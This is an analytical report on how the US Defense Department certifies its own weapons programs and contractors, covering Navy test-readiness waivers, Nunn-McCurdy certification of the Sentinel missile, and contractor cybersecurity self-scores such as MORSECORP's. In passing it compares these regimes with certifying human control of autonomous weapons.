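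A realistic test and a program manager willing to delay full production kept a bad certificate from leading to a bad purchase of the Navy Multiband Terminal, which connects ships to military satellites. The terminal's latest software ran for an average of 338 hours between failures, against a requirement of 1,100. The manager asked for a waiver because the test plan lacked approval, but not for the reliability or the immature software. In the operational test, 11 of 14 users surveyed said they normally had to reboot the terminal to get it working again, which took five to ten minutes. DOT&E found it unsuitable. The manager then delayed full production for a year and fixed the problems, and the testers confirmed the improvement.

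### A test with clean fingerprints

The closest these audits came to finding a false statement was a report by the Navy's operational test command that the Identity Dominance System could support all its missions. Navy boarding teams use the system to check people on ships against watch lists of suspects, and it had to match a fingerprint against 100,000 records within one minute. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Naval Sea Systems Command Needs to Improve Management of Waiver and Deferral* (2015), the operational test in 2012 used artificial lists whose "pristine" prints were easier to read than real ones. The command's staff knew about the artificial lists but did not report them as a limitation of the test, and later agreed that they should have.

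The first test with real fingerprints came only after the Navy had ordered a design change in February 2013. Matching took longer and overall performance fell. The auditors called the earlier test results misleading. The operational test command is organisationally separate from the program office, so this case shows that a test can mislead even when somebody other than the developer runs it. A test of human control could mislead in the same way. If soldiers practise with sharp video of tanks in an empty field, their success would be weak evidence that they could recognise a bus through smoke.

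The program manager had also bypassed the deferral process. Ten requirements would be missing from the first units, and the system had failed or partly failed tests of another 13. Instead of asking the staff of the Chief of Naval Operations for deferrals, the manager obtained a memorandum from the program's sponsor. It cited budget limits and the schedule but did not include the required analysis of how the gaps would affect the fleet. The Navy called it a "requirements clarification letter" and argued that the affected requirements no longer needed testing. The auditors disagreed because the requirements document had not changed and the memorandum ruled out permanently removing the requirements.

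### Would a waiver have helped?

The Navy objected that the auditors had misunderstood the readiness review. It said the review is the last step in months of work, during which experts examine each criterion and brief the executive officer several times. The Navy argued that a missing waiver therefore did not mean the officer was uninformed, and that briefing charts were not the officer's only source of information about problems.

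This is a good reply to the auditors' strongest claim, that executive officers could not effectively consider whether the programs were ready. A waiver would not have fixed any deficiencies either. The E-2D's officials properly requested a waiver for a deficiency in radar detection, and the Standard Missile-6 program requested eight deferrals, yet both programs are among the six with weaknesses in their main missions. The auditors agreed that executive officers had other sources of information, but said that a waiver request draws attention to the specific shortfall.

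The Navy's reply is less convincing if the certificate is also meant for people outside the program. An executive officer may hear about a deficiency in conversation, but a congressional committee or an inspector two years later will have only the documents. The auditors blamed the missing requests mostly on rules that did not plainly say a manager had to request a waiver for every unmet criterion. One buying command had cancelled its guidance on waivers in 2009, and another was using an instruction from 1988.

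The Standard Missile-6, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, shows how a deferral can also keep a program away from outside scrutiny. Three of its deferrals affected primary requirements, the ones most important to the case for buying the missile. These deferrals were understandable, because two tests had to wait for upgrades to the ships' combat system, and safety rules prevented the Navy from storing developmental missiles on a combat ship to see whether they would still launch. But the sponsor went nearly two years without contacting the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had approved the requirements. The Joint Chiefs would have reviewed the program if it had reached initial service more than 12 months late. By deferring the tests, the program could keep to its schedule and avoid that review.

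All three audits came out after the production decisions, which was inevitable given how the auditors selected the programs. The first was published 16 months after the last of the nine decisions. An earlier DoD OIG report, on the P-8A, came out in June 2013, about seven months before that aircraft's production decision, and called for additional critical testing first. The Navy had time to act on the warning but still entered full production with aircraft that fell short.

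### When the requirement leaves out the mission

A program can also satisfy its main requirements without being able to do its job. The P-8A's primary requirements covered matters such as carrying 10,000 pounds of sonar buoys and torpedoes over a radius of 1,200 nautical miles. The Navy gave lower priority to the requirements for finding and attacking submarines. DOT&E warned that, in an extreme case, a contractor could deliver an aircraft that met every primary requirement but had no mission capability. The Navy answered that it made sense to concentrate on the new airframe because the sensors came from mature technology already in use on the older P-3C.

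A certificate of human control would have the same weakness if it covered the off switch and the display but not whether a commander can recognise a bad attack in time to stop it.

The P-8A case also shows that an audit can help even when officials already know about a problem. In October 2013 the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs told DOT&E that clearer language on primary requirements would go into the department's manual. Ten months later the auditors received a list of 27 major changes planned for the manual, and none dealt directly with the problem. In response to the audit, the Joint Chiefs then agreed to add the language.

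### What happened to the Navy recommendations

The Navy agreed to clarify its rules and in 2015 promised interim guidance that would require the executive officer to name each unmet criterion and explain why the program was going ahead anyway. Briefings would have to cover all 20 criteria, and waivers would be renamed "deviations from SECNAV [Secretary of the Navy] policy". But the Navy refused to give the Joint Chiefs a larger role in approving exceptions, saying this would be a significant administrative burden. An officer on the Joint Chiefs' staff agreed with the auditors and described the existing arrangement as a "potential gap in the risk assessment mechanism".

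The auditors' October 2015 report described the corrective work as still under way, so the audits show what was promised but not whether the recommendations were closed. Four years later the Navy replaced its instruction with the Department of the Navy's *NAVINST 5000.2F Implementation of DAS and JCIDS* (2019), which also provides for "quick reaction assessments" in the operational testing of accelerated programs. The *Test Execution Handbook* (2023) of OPTEVFOR, the Navy's test command, still lists a procedure for "certification exceptions", so the Navy kept a way to declare shortfalls. Finding out whether program managers now use it whenever they should would take another count like the one in 2015.

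### Certificates for sharing data

The P-8A lacked the agreement of the Joint Interoperability Test Command, part of the Defense Information Systems Agency. This command certifies that a system can exchange information with other services' systems without awkward workarounds or disruption to their networks. Commanders need these exchanges to make good decisions. If an Army unit cannot quickly read data from an Air Force sensor, a person deciding on an attack may have to rely on outdated information about the target area.

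The test command does not belong to the service that owns the system, so this is not pure self-certification. But the owner has to seek the certificate and pay for it, so the typical failure is a missing certificate, which an auditor can find by counting certificates.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2003) counted the certificates held for 26 ground and surface systems that process intelligence data. The department required all new systems, and many existing ones, to have a certificate before fielding. In December 2002 only two of the 26 had one. Certification was in progress for three others, planned for 14 and not planned for seven. The services had already fielded 21 of the 24 systems without a certificate.

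Cost alone does not seem to explain the missing certificates, since certifying the Army's $95 million Common Ground Station cost $388,000, or about 0.4 percent of its price. Officials told GAO that some managers did not know about the requirement or thought their systems too immature for testing, even though the systems were already in use. Others feared that testing would reveal a need for expensive changes. The services also sometimes put their own requirements ahead of joint ones. Most importantly, some authorities approved systems for fielding without checking whether they had a certificate, and a certification requirement does little without that check.

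GAO had already found the certification process ineffective in 1998, and the department did not know how many systems needed a certificate. Systems could get temporary waivers, typically for one year. The department responded to the 1998 finding with a watch list for systems that had trouble exchanging data, but it added the intelligence program only in January 2003, after considering GAO's new findings.

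The department supported GAO's call for stronger enforcement, and GAO later marked that recommendation "Closed – Implemented". In its explanation, GAO mentioned the watch list and reported that 22 of the 26 systems had formal certification plans, but that the number certified was still two. The entry is undated, but neighbouring ones describe events in 2005. GAO had asked the department to examine the delays and strengthen discipline, so it could reasonably accept these steps as a response. However, this means a recommendation can be marked "implemented" when officials have made plans but the problem remains.

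GAO had also recommended that the department consider paying for certification centrally if lack of money proved a serious obstacle, but it closed the recommendation as not implemented. The department gave the test command an extra $750,000 to oversee the program's testing and certification, but the services still had to pay for the tests.

There is little later evidence of improvement. In 2006, GAO reported that the department had struggled to win the services' support for joint programs meant to solve such problems, but GAO did not count certificates. In August 2012, the joint testers warned that taking the P-8A aircraft into its operational test with its deficiencies carried a high risk to the mission. They were right to refuse a certificate then, but the test went ahead. The aircraft obtained a conditional certificate in October 2013, after the test but before full production. It still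 met five requirements only partially, failed one, and had not been tested on another.

### Faster approvals for counter-drone weapons

Defense Secretary Hegseth's two memos on counter-drone weapons from fall 2026 shorten a different set of approvals. Vincent reported that the September 28 memo covers permission to use radio frequencies, weapon safety reviews and the "authority to operate", which software needs before the military can use it. Hegseth wants to cut the time for granting this authority from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing and validation. Neither of Vincent's articles mentions the Navy's readiness certificate or the joint data-exchange certificate. The authority to operate is the nearest equivalent, since security documents are among the Navy's criteria for entering an operational test.

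Some of the changes could save time without weakening the checks. The counter-drone task force is to collect technical data, common hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that each service does not have to start from nothing. But faster approval for tested systems makes honest test results more important, because the officials who approve the software will have less time to notice a problem like the artificial fingerprints.

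The memos also change the incentives of the people who grant approvals. In the corrected version of November 5, according to Vincent, Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. The rule has a good reason, since a base without defenses is in danger while the paperwork circulates. However, Vincent describes no matching duty to report approvals that officials grant despite unresolved deficiencies, so a safety reviewer would have to explain a request for two more weeks of testing but not an immediate approval.

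This matters more for counter-drone weapons than for most others, because those that defend staffed bases can be exempt from the senior review. The routine approvals are then among the few chances for somebody outside the program to object. The corrected memo also drops a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel. According to a footnote, the purpose of the correction was to remove references to that lawyer's post, so the sentence was probably dropped for that reason and not to abolish the review.

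## Certifications to Congress for weapons programs over budget

When a major weapon becomes far more expensive than planned, the law requires the Defense Department to cancel it unless the Secretary of Defense certifies five findings to Congress. This is also self-certification, but at a much higher level than the Navy's readiness certificates, and it attracts far more attention. The findings range from a cost estimate, which an auditor can examine, to the opinion that the weapon is essential to national security. A certificate of human control would also combine findings an auditor can examine with matters of opinion.

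### How the Nunn-McCurdy law works

The law is named after Senator Sam Nunn and Representative David McCurdy, who responded to cost overruns on the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile in the early 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, last updated in 2016, Congress at first wanted only a report, hoping that bad publicity would restrain spending. Senator John Tower compared reporting an overrun after the fact to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks".

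The department tracks two average costs per unit for each major program. One covers development, procurement and construction, and the other covers procurement alone. It compares both with the program's current baseline, which is the latest approved estimate, and with the original baseline from the start of full development.

| Type of breach | Growth over current baseline | Growth over original baseline | Consequence |
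|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15 percent | 30 percent | The department notifies Congress |
| Critical | 25 percent | 50 percent | The department must end the program or certify it |

Congress added the original baseline in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2006 because the department had been able to avoid a breach by revising its estimate. GAO's *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011) shows that reported breaches rose from 7 in 2004 to 17 in 2005, the first year under the new rule, and that 13 of the 17 were breaches of the original baseline.

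Even a correct calculation of unit cost can mislead. The department once cut its order for a small guided bomb from 24,000 to 12,600 because it needed fewer. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the program's unit cost rose by 17 percent, a significant breach, because the development costs were divided among fewer bombs. Congress later relaxed some of the consequences for critical breaches that result mainly from such changes in quantity.

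After a critical breach, the department has to establish the cause and estimate the cost of finishing the program, changing it or replacing it. Since 2009, termination has been the default. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, the Secretary can prevent it only by certifying in writing, within 60 days of the due date of a cost report, that:

- continuing the program is essential to national security;
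- no cheaper alternative would provide acceptable capability to meet the joint military requirement;
- the director of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation (CAPE), the Pentagon's cost-analysis office, has found the new unit-cost estimates reasonable;
- the program is a higher priority than the programs that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management structure is adequate to control unit costs.

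The Secretary must send Congress the basis for each finding, with supporting documents. A certified program also normally loses its latest milestone approval, the permission to enter its current phase. The department must restructure the program and approve it again before signing most new contracts.

### The certification of the Sentinel missile

The Sentinel is a nuclear missile that Northrop Grumman is developing to replace the Minuteman III, which has been in service for about 50 years. The program also includes launch silos, command centers and software. On January 18, 2024, the Air Force notified Congress of a critical breach. William LaPlante, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, led the review and certified the program on July 8. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin had delegated the decision to him, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. LaPlante was also responsible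 for the program's milestone approvals.

The Department of Defense put the cost of a "reasonably modified" program at $140.9 billion, 81 percent more than its September 2020 estimate. That implies an earlier figure of about $78 billion. *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review* (Liang, 2024) gives the new total in 2020 dollars and the planned number of missiles as 659. If the planned number has not changed since 2020, the cost per missile, including its share of the silos and command centers, rose from about $118 million to $214 million.

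The cost finding had the strongest evidence behind it, because CAPE is not part of the Air Force and had analysed the program for months. But CAPE also produced the $140.9 billion estimate, so its director was in effect vouching for the office's own work. The estimate was also a forecast for a design that soon changed. *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* (Hadley, 2026) reports that the Air Force decided in spring 2025 to dig 450 new silos instead of reusing the old ones, and that 120 of them could be on land it doesn't yet own.

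The finding on alternatives combined evidence with judgment. Analysts can estimate what another missile would cost, but the department decides what it needs the missile to do and therefore which alternatives are acceptable. One alternative was to keep the Minuteman III for longer. GAO's *National Security Snapshot* (2026) reports that the Air Force may have to do so anyway because of Sentinel's delays, operating the old missile through 2050, 14 years longer than planned. This weakens the argument that Sentinel is the only acceptable option, but not by much, because GAO also warns about the old missile's upkeep and the supply of parts for test flights.

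Two other findings were almost entirely judgments. The department based its finding that Sentinel was essential on its own 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which had concluded that the country needed modern nuclear forces on land, at sea and in the air. An auditor can confirm that the review reached this conclusion, but not that the conclusion was right. The finding on priority was a choice among weapons, and the department's announcement did not name the programs that would lose money, so readers could not judge what it was giving up.

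The management finding is the most doubtful. LaPlante certified that the management structure was adequate while ordering the Air Force to restructure the program to "ensure an appropriate management structure is in place". The Department of Defense (2024) also quoted LaPlante as saying that the certification "does not indicate business as usual". If the finding described the program as it stood in July 2024, it is hard to reconcile with the order to restructure. LaPlante is partly excused because, under the law, the department is expected to put the certified structure in place during the restructuring. On that reading, LaPlante was certifying a plan. GAO's April 2025 report on the causes of the breach is restricted, so the public can't compare the plan with GAO's findings.

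### What GAO has found since

By February 2026, GAO had reported that the first flight had slipped by about four years, to March 2028. The Air Force still had to develop an integrated master schedule, and it had no risk management plan for moving from the old missile to the new one. Both gaps are evidence against the management finding, though the missing risk plan concerns the transition as well as the Sentinel program. General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's most critical weapons programs, replied that GAO's report "does not reflect where we are today", according to Defense One (2026).

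In July, GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that it was still unclear whether the cost and schedule estimates from the 2024 review were reliable. Only four of the program's 15 critical technologies were mature. Programmers had completed about 18 percent of the software code, and the number of lines had barely changed since late 2024 because the team was working on requirements first. The program also had no approved cybersecurity strategy.

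A new definition of "first flight" makes the program seem to have gained time if only the dates are compared. The term originally meant a launch from a silo, which the Air Force now expects in the third quarter of fiscal year 2030. The Air Force now plans five flights from an above-ground pad, starting in 2027, so the "first flight" will come earlier than March 2028. Starting with simpler tests is still sensible, since engineers will learn sooner how the missile performs.

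White told senators in April that an official cost estimate would be complete by the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* later reported that the new figures were not ready. On December 5, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says* (Wolfe, 2026) described a new certification for full development as near. So 29 months after LaPlante certified that the estimates were reasonable, the department had still not approved a new baseline for measuring costs.

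### How many programs survive a critical breach

GAO's 2011 study counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, 39 of them critical. The Congressional Research Service listed eight more critical breaches from 2010 and 2011, and its briefing *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives 12 for the ten years beginning in 2012. The total is about 59 critical breaches in 25 years, although the two offices' counts for 2009 differ by one.

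The department rarely refuses to recertify a program. GAO found only two programs up to 2009 that had not been recertified, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter and a Navy missile defense system, which accounted for about 5 percent of the critical breaches in that period. The department also ended five other programs after a breach, including the Comanche helicopter, but GAO could not tell whether the breaches were the reason. GAO's figures end in 2009, the year termination became the default, so they can't be used to tell whether the stricter rule led to more refusals.

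One explanation is that the test is too easy to pass. The watchdog group POGO complains in its fact sheet *Amend the Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* that the Secretary can reinstate programs despite massive overruns and major delays. The same department that wants the weapon also decides what it is needed for and judges whether it is essential.

The other explanation is that most of the programs really are necessary. A weapon usually reaches a critical breach after several rounds of approval, and often after the country has paid for much of it. Of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, 20 came during production. At that stage finishing the program may well be cheaper than starting again, even if approving it was a mistake. Officials can also cancel a failing program without waiting for a certification decision. The department recently cut a planned class of 20 frigates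 to two ships and ended the Army's M-10 Booker combat vehicle. In April 2026 the Space Force canceled a ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years and $7 billion.

Both explanations predict a low refusal rate, so what happened to programs after their first breach is better evidence. Eighteen of the 47 programs in GAO's study breached more than once, and a missile-warning satellite program did so four times. The department recertified all but one of the repeat breachers that needed recertification. Some of the later breaches were only significant ones, and the stricter baseline may have caused others. Even so, 18 of 47 is a poor record if the department was supposed to have costs under control. It suggests that the management finding is a weak test, but not that the weapons were unnecessary.

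The law may still have deterred some overruns. Breaches fell from an average of about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the decade from 2012. But the Congressional Research Service suggests that tighter budgets, fewer new programs and better cost estimates also contributed to the decline, and the 2009 reform may have helped improve the estimates.

### Approval before full development

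Officials must also certify major programs earlier, when they approve them for full development at a decision called Milestone B. This certification matters more than the rescue certificate in one respect, because the department has spent less by then and can change course more cheaply.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) found that most programs pass these early reviews by "relying on paperwork and promises rather than actual product performance". Budget rules encourage this, because a program that is slow to commit its money may lose it to another. A 2017 RAND study of Air Force programs, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that those with extreme cost growth had typically received Milestone B approval too early.

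Sentinel fits this pattern. It entered full development in September 2020, but more than five years later most of its critical technologies were still immature, and engineers were still designing the silo and the launch control center. GAO recommends that programs have mature technologies before they start development. An auditor could have checked whether Sentinel's were mature in 2020 by asking for test results.

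GAO bases its broader advice on the practices of successful commercial companies, which release a basic product early and improve it in stages. Sentinel officials considered that approach but preferred to deliver the missile in increments because of its role in nuclear deterrence. Their concern is reasonable, since missing features are more dangerous in a deployed nuclear missile than in a phone. But it doesn't justify starting development with immature technology.

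### What the 2025 and 2026 reforms changed

The recent reforms aim mainly at speed. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the department to simplify how it buys weapons. In November, Hegseth announced a "Warfighting Acquisition System" and directed the department to abolish its process for setting joint weapons requirements. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 included many more reforms, though Congress dropped or weakened several proposals before passing it. Obis reports in *Senate lawmakers bring back acquisition reforms dropped from final 2026 NDAA* that the Senate committee's next bill revives some of these.

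The end of the old requirements process could affect the Nunn-McCurdy finding on alternatives, because officials compare those alternatives with a joint military requirement. If the department can change requirements more quickly, it could accept a cheaper weapon that meets most of its needs. It could also rewrite a requirement so that only the over-budget weapon qualifies. The department also plans to manage weapons in groups rather than individually, which could make it harder to trace cost growth to a single program.

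More programs may also fall outside the Nunn-McCurdy test. It applies only to major programs, which the Congressional Research Service defines as those costing more than about $3.1 billion to buy or $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, plus others that the Secretary designates. Many small drone programs would fall below these thresholds. The department is also making more use of a faster purchasing route for prototypes and quick fielding, which the test doesn't cover. GAO counted 23 of the costliest programs on that route in 2026, worth at least $49 billion. Of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025, 18 did so with immature technologies.

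The Army's augmented-reality headset for soldiers shows what can go wrong on the fast route. The Army made nearly 10,000 headsets in two versions. Soldiers criticised the first version in operational testing, and the Army never ran operational tests on the second. An Army evaluation found that the headsets were hard to wear and worked no better than existing equipment, so the Army is putting them into storage. In July 2026 the department agreed with GAO's recommendation that programs on the fast route should start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately.

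### Certifying a number and certifying a judgment

Cost growth is easier to check than necessity, but the figure depends on how it is calculated. In June 2025, GAO put Sentinel's total cost at more than $129 billion, nearly $35 billion above the initial estimate. That is growth of about 37 percent, less than half the department's figure, presumably because the two calculations use different price years or include different costs. An auditor can ask for both sets of figures and find out why they differ, but no records would settle a disagreement between LaPlante and a critic who thinks submarines and bombers are enough to deter a nuclear attack.

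Certifying a judgment can still be useful because it puts a named official on record with reasons that Congress can challenge. Under Nunn-McCurdy, officials also can't choose when to make that judgment, because they have to justify the program or end it once its costs pass the critical threshold.

Directive 3000.09 has no comparable threshold for autonomous weapons. The owner judges whether a change is substantial enough to need a new senior review, and a numerical trigger would leave less room for discretion. For example, if the loitering munition attacked the wrong vehicle in 2 percent of its tests before approval, the rule could suspend that approval if the rate in later tests or in combat reached 3 percent. Senior officials might still decide that soldiers needed the munition, but they would have to sign a new approval knowing that it had become less accurate.

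## Contractors' scores of their own cybersecurity

Defense contractors also certify themselves. Since late 2020, companies that hold sensitive defense information have done this by scoring their own networks against a fixed list of security controls. An assessor with access to the network can recalculate the score, so the self-reported result can be compared directly with an independent one.

### The 110 controls and the score

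The rules protect controlled unclassified information, such as technical data about a weapon, which isn't secret but could help an adversary. Companies that keep such information on their own networks must follow Special Publication 800-171 of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The standard has 110 requirements, usually called controls. For example, users must prove their identity with more than a password, and computers must lock after a period of inactivity.

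A contractor that has implemented every control scores 110. It loses one point for each missing control, or more if the gap is more dangerous, so the score can fall as low as -203. The contractor calculates the score itself and enters it in a department database, the Supplier Performance Risk System. A contractor that honestly reports a low score informs the department of the gap, as it would by requesting a waiver.

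### What auditors found in 2019

Before contractors reported scores, the department mostly took their compliance on trust. In June 2018 the Secretary of Defense asked the inspector general to check whether they complied. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) started with 26 of the 12,075 contractors that had contracts worth at least $1 million. The auditors dropped 17, some because their contracts had expired or involved no controlled information, and added one that an earlier audit had criticised. They examined the security controls of nine of the resulting ten.

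All nine contractors had weaknesses. Seven did not enforce strong passwords, six were slow to fix known vulnerabilities, and six did not protect information on removable media such as USB drives. The auditors' summary lists seven contractors that did not consistently require a second proof of identity, but the body of the report lists nine.

Contractor G, which worked for the department's testing office, DOT&E, had 638 known vulnerabilities in July 2018. In September, 432 of them were still unfixed, including 37 critical ones. An official at the company told the auditors that keeping a complete list of unfixed vulnerabilities would take too much effort.

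The auditors found such problems at all nine contractors, but the sample was small and not random, so this doesn't show that every contractor had them. Some findings are also disputable. The auditors criticised contractors whose computers locked only after 60 minutes of inactivity, but the NIST standard sets no time limit. The 15-minute limit that the auditors preferred applies to the department's own systems. When they recommended extending it to contractors, the office of the department's chief information officer replied that federal rules prohibited this. So an auditor and a contractor can disagree about compliance even with a written list of 110 controls. However, the auditors also found 432 unfixed vulnerabilities, which differences of interpretation do not explain.

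Officials had mostly not checked contractors' cybersecurity. Contractor B had certified its own compliance, and a Navy lawyer considered this sufficient oversight. The auditors found that Contractor B had left critical or high-risk vulnerabilities unfixed and had not required multifactor authentication on all its workstations. Unless the company had disclosed these gaps, its certification was false.

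An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that two other contractors complied fully because they had written security plans. The DoD Office of Inspector General pointed out that a plan describes what a company intends to do and doesn't prove that the controls work. Some officials also doubted that they had the right to inspect a contractor's network. A 2017 memorandum had added to the confusion by noting that the standard contract clause did not require the government to monitor compliance. The department also didn't know which of its contractors held controlled information.

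### MORSECORP's 104 and -142

MORSECORP, a contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company its score was -142. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company did not correct the score in the department's database until June 2023, three months after the government had served it with a subpoena about its cybersecurity.

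The reported score implied that MORSECORP had lost only 6 of the 313 points between the top and bottom of the scale. According to the consultant, it had lost 252, or about 80 percent. Some of its controls could have deteriorated in the 18 months between the two scores, but this is unlikely to explain a difference of 246 points. The company also admitted that it had not fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. Until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104, it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems.

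The consultant's assessment found the error, but MORSECORP left the wrong score in place for another 11 months. Department officials who consulted the database during that time would have seen a nearly perfect score. An independent assessment is of limited use to the government if only the company receives the result.

MORSECORP's own head of security sued the company in January 2023 under the False Claims Act, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Key Takeaways from DOJ’s Continued Cybersecurity Enforcement*. The Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf when they believe somebody has knowingly submitted false claims for public money. The complaint alleged that the company had won contracts worth tens of millions of dollars by misrepresenting its cybersecurity, and that senior executives knew of the failures.

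MORSECORP settled in March 2025 for $4.6 million, of which the whistleblower received $851,000. The company accepted responsibility for the facts about its scores and controls, but those listed in the Department of Justice announcement do not include an admission that anyone knew the score of 104 was wrong when the company submitted it. The company's delay in updating the score after July 2022 is harder to excuse. *For Better or MORSE* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes this as the first False Claims Act settlement based on a contractor's failure to reassess and promptly update its score.

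Such cases may do little to deter other contractors. According to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025), the settlement was the ninth in a cyber-fraud initiative that the Justice Department announced in 2021, and only the third to focus on the NIST controls. The two largest were for about $11 million each. Unless its head of security objects, a company that inflates its score might reasonably expect to get away with it, because there are thousands of contractors and so few settlements.

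### The certification program

Congress had already required something stricter. In December 2019 it ordered the department to create a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity, which became the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The department simplified the framework in 2021 after complaints about cost, and the final rule took effect in December 2024. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) describes its levels:

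| Level | Information the contractor holds | Who assesses it | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs protection but is not controlled unclassified information | The contractor | 15 basic ones |
| 2, self-assessed | Controlled, but not critical to national security | The contractor | All 110 controls |
| 2, outside assessment | Controlled and critical to national security | An authorised private assessor | All 110 controls |
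| 3 | Controlled, for the highest-priority programs | Government assessors, after the contractor has passed Level 2 | 24 additional ones |

Contractors that assess themselves must also affirm every year that they comply, which makes it harder for a company to leave an old score in place. If a company keeps billing the government while knowing that it does not comply, prosecutors have a recent, dated statement to compare with the facts.

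The department planned to introduce the requirements in four phases. Phase I, which relies on self-assessment, is in force. Phase II would have made outside assessments a condition of many contracts from November 10, 2026, but on July 13 the department suspended it. The official announcement, the Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), kept all the self-assessment requirements.

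The suspension also affects some contracts that already required an assessment by a private assessor or by the government. Crowell & Moring's *Department of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) reports that contracting officers must remove those requirements before they next extend the contract or during its next scheduled administrative change, at the latest. For now, the department is relying more on contractors' own scores than it had planned, even for information it considers critical to national security.

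A task force had 60 days to review the program. In September the department was still reading more than 1,100 responses from industry (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's longstanding problems.

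While outside assessments are on hold, the department expects to enforce the NIST standard through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments". If officials chose some of the contractors for government-led assessments at random and published the new scores beside the self-reported ones, without naming companies, outsiders could learn whether MORSECORP was an extreme case or a typical one.

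### Cost and the shortage of assessors

The main argument for the suspension was cost. In one of the July memos, quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the chief information officer described "significant and often prohibitive burdens" on contractors, especially small ones. The head of the Small Business Administration cited more than 100,000 affected small businesses and costs approaching $600,000, according to GovCon Wire. SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026) put the estimated cost to small businesses at more than $7 billion. That averages about $70,000 for each of 100,000 businesses, so $600,000 is presumably far more than a typical business would pay.

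Even the lower figure could persuade a small machine shop to give up defense work, and the department would lose a supplier. But both figures are for compliance as a whole, and contractors with controlled information had to implement the 110 controls long before Phase II. A company that had done so would mainly need to pay for documentation and the assessor. If many companies expect much larger bills, one likely reason is that they haven't yet implemented the controls.

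The shortage of assessors is a stronger practical objection. There were only around 100 authorised assessment organisations in May 2026. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) quotes experts who believed the program needed thousands to shorten waiting times and lower fees. A secure company could lose a contract because nobody was free to assess it. Introducing the requirement more slowly, starting with the most sensitive contracts, would have been one way to deal with this without suspending outside assessment altogether.

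Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, also argues that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment captures a single moment while threats keep changing. Davies is right, but the same is true of a self-assessment. Harper also reports a more original criticism, that the program barely considers the machines on a factory floor, which attackers could disrupt without stealing any data.

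Contractors also have a fair complaint about the department, because they can't easily protect the right files if it hasn't identified them. In 2019 the inspector general's auditors found that officials did not consistently mark controlled information or tell contractors which kinds they would receive. Seven years later, companies were still telling the department that inconsistent marking was a major problem.

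Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, still defended the program in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), arguing that this is the wrong moment to loosen the standard. More than half of the industry respondents favoured the pause, but these are the companies that would have had to pay for assessments. The assessors, who earn money from those assessments, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Despite their financial interest, Davies conceded that the department still needed an answer.

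*Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) describes two August surveys, by Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which suggest that contractors' confidence has grown faster than their ability to demonstrate compliance. In a later survey by Redspin, most respondents had either achieved Level 2 certification or were still working towards it despite the pause in Phase 2, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. All three companies that conducted the surveys have a commercial interest in the subject.

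### Who checks the assessors

Outside assessment also depends on qualified assessors. A nonprofit called the Cyber AB, under a contract with the department, authorises assessment organisations once they have met 12 requirements. For the 2025 audit, the inspector general's staff reviewed 11 of the 48 organisations authorised by September 2023.

The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of the 11 organisations. For four, it had not verified that the person responsible for quality control held the right certificates. Its chief executive did not think that this person needed technical skills, and the department had communicated the requirement only verbally. The Cyber AB had also not adequately checked whether any of the 11 employed both a certified assessor and a certified quality-control lead. When an organisation reported such people as staff, the Cyber AB asked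 for their business email addresses and accepted any address in the company's usual format, so a former employee whose account was still active would have passed.

These are mostly paperwork failures, and the audit doesn't show that an unqualified assessor approved an insecure contractor. The auditors also watched government assessors examine three organisations that wanted to become assessors, and concluded that two should have failed because each fell short on a control about disabling inactive accounts. One, a company with two employees, had not defined how long an account could be inactive. The government assessors thought it met the intent of the rule because it was unlikely to need to disable either account.

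That was a sensible reading, but a single unmet control meant failure under the rules for these assessments. This gives assessors a reason to overlook small gaps. They would have less reason with a graded score, because they could deduct points and still pass the company.

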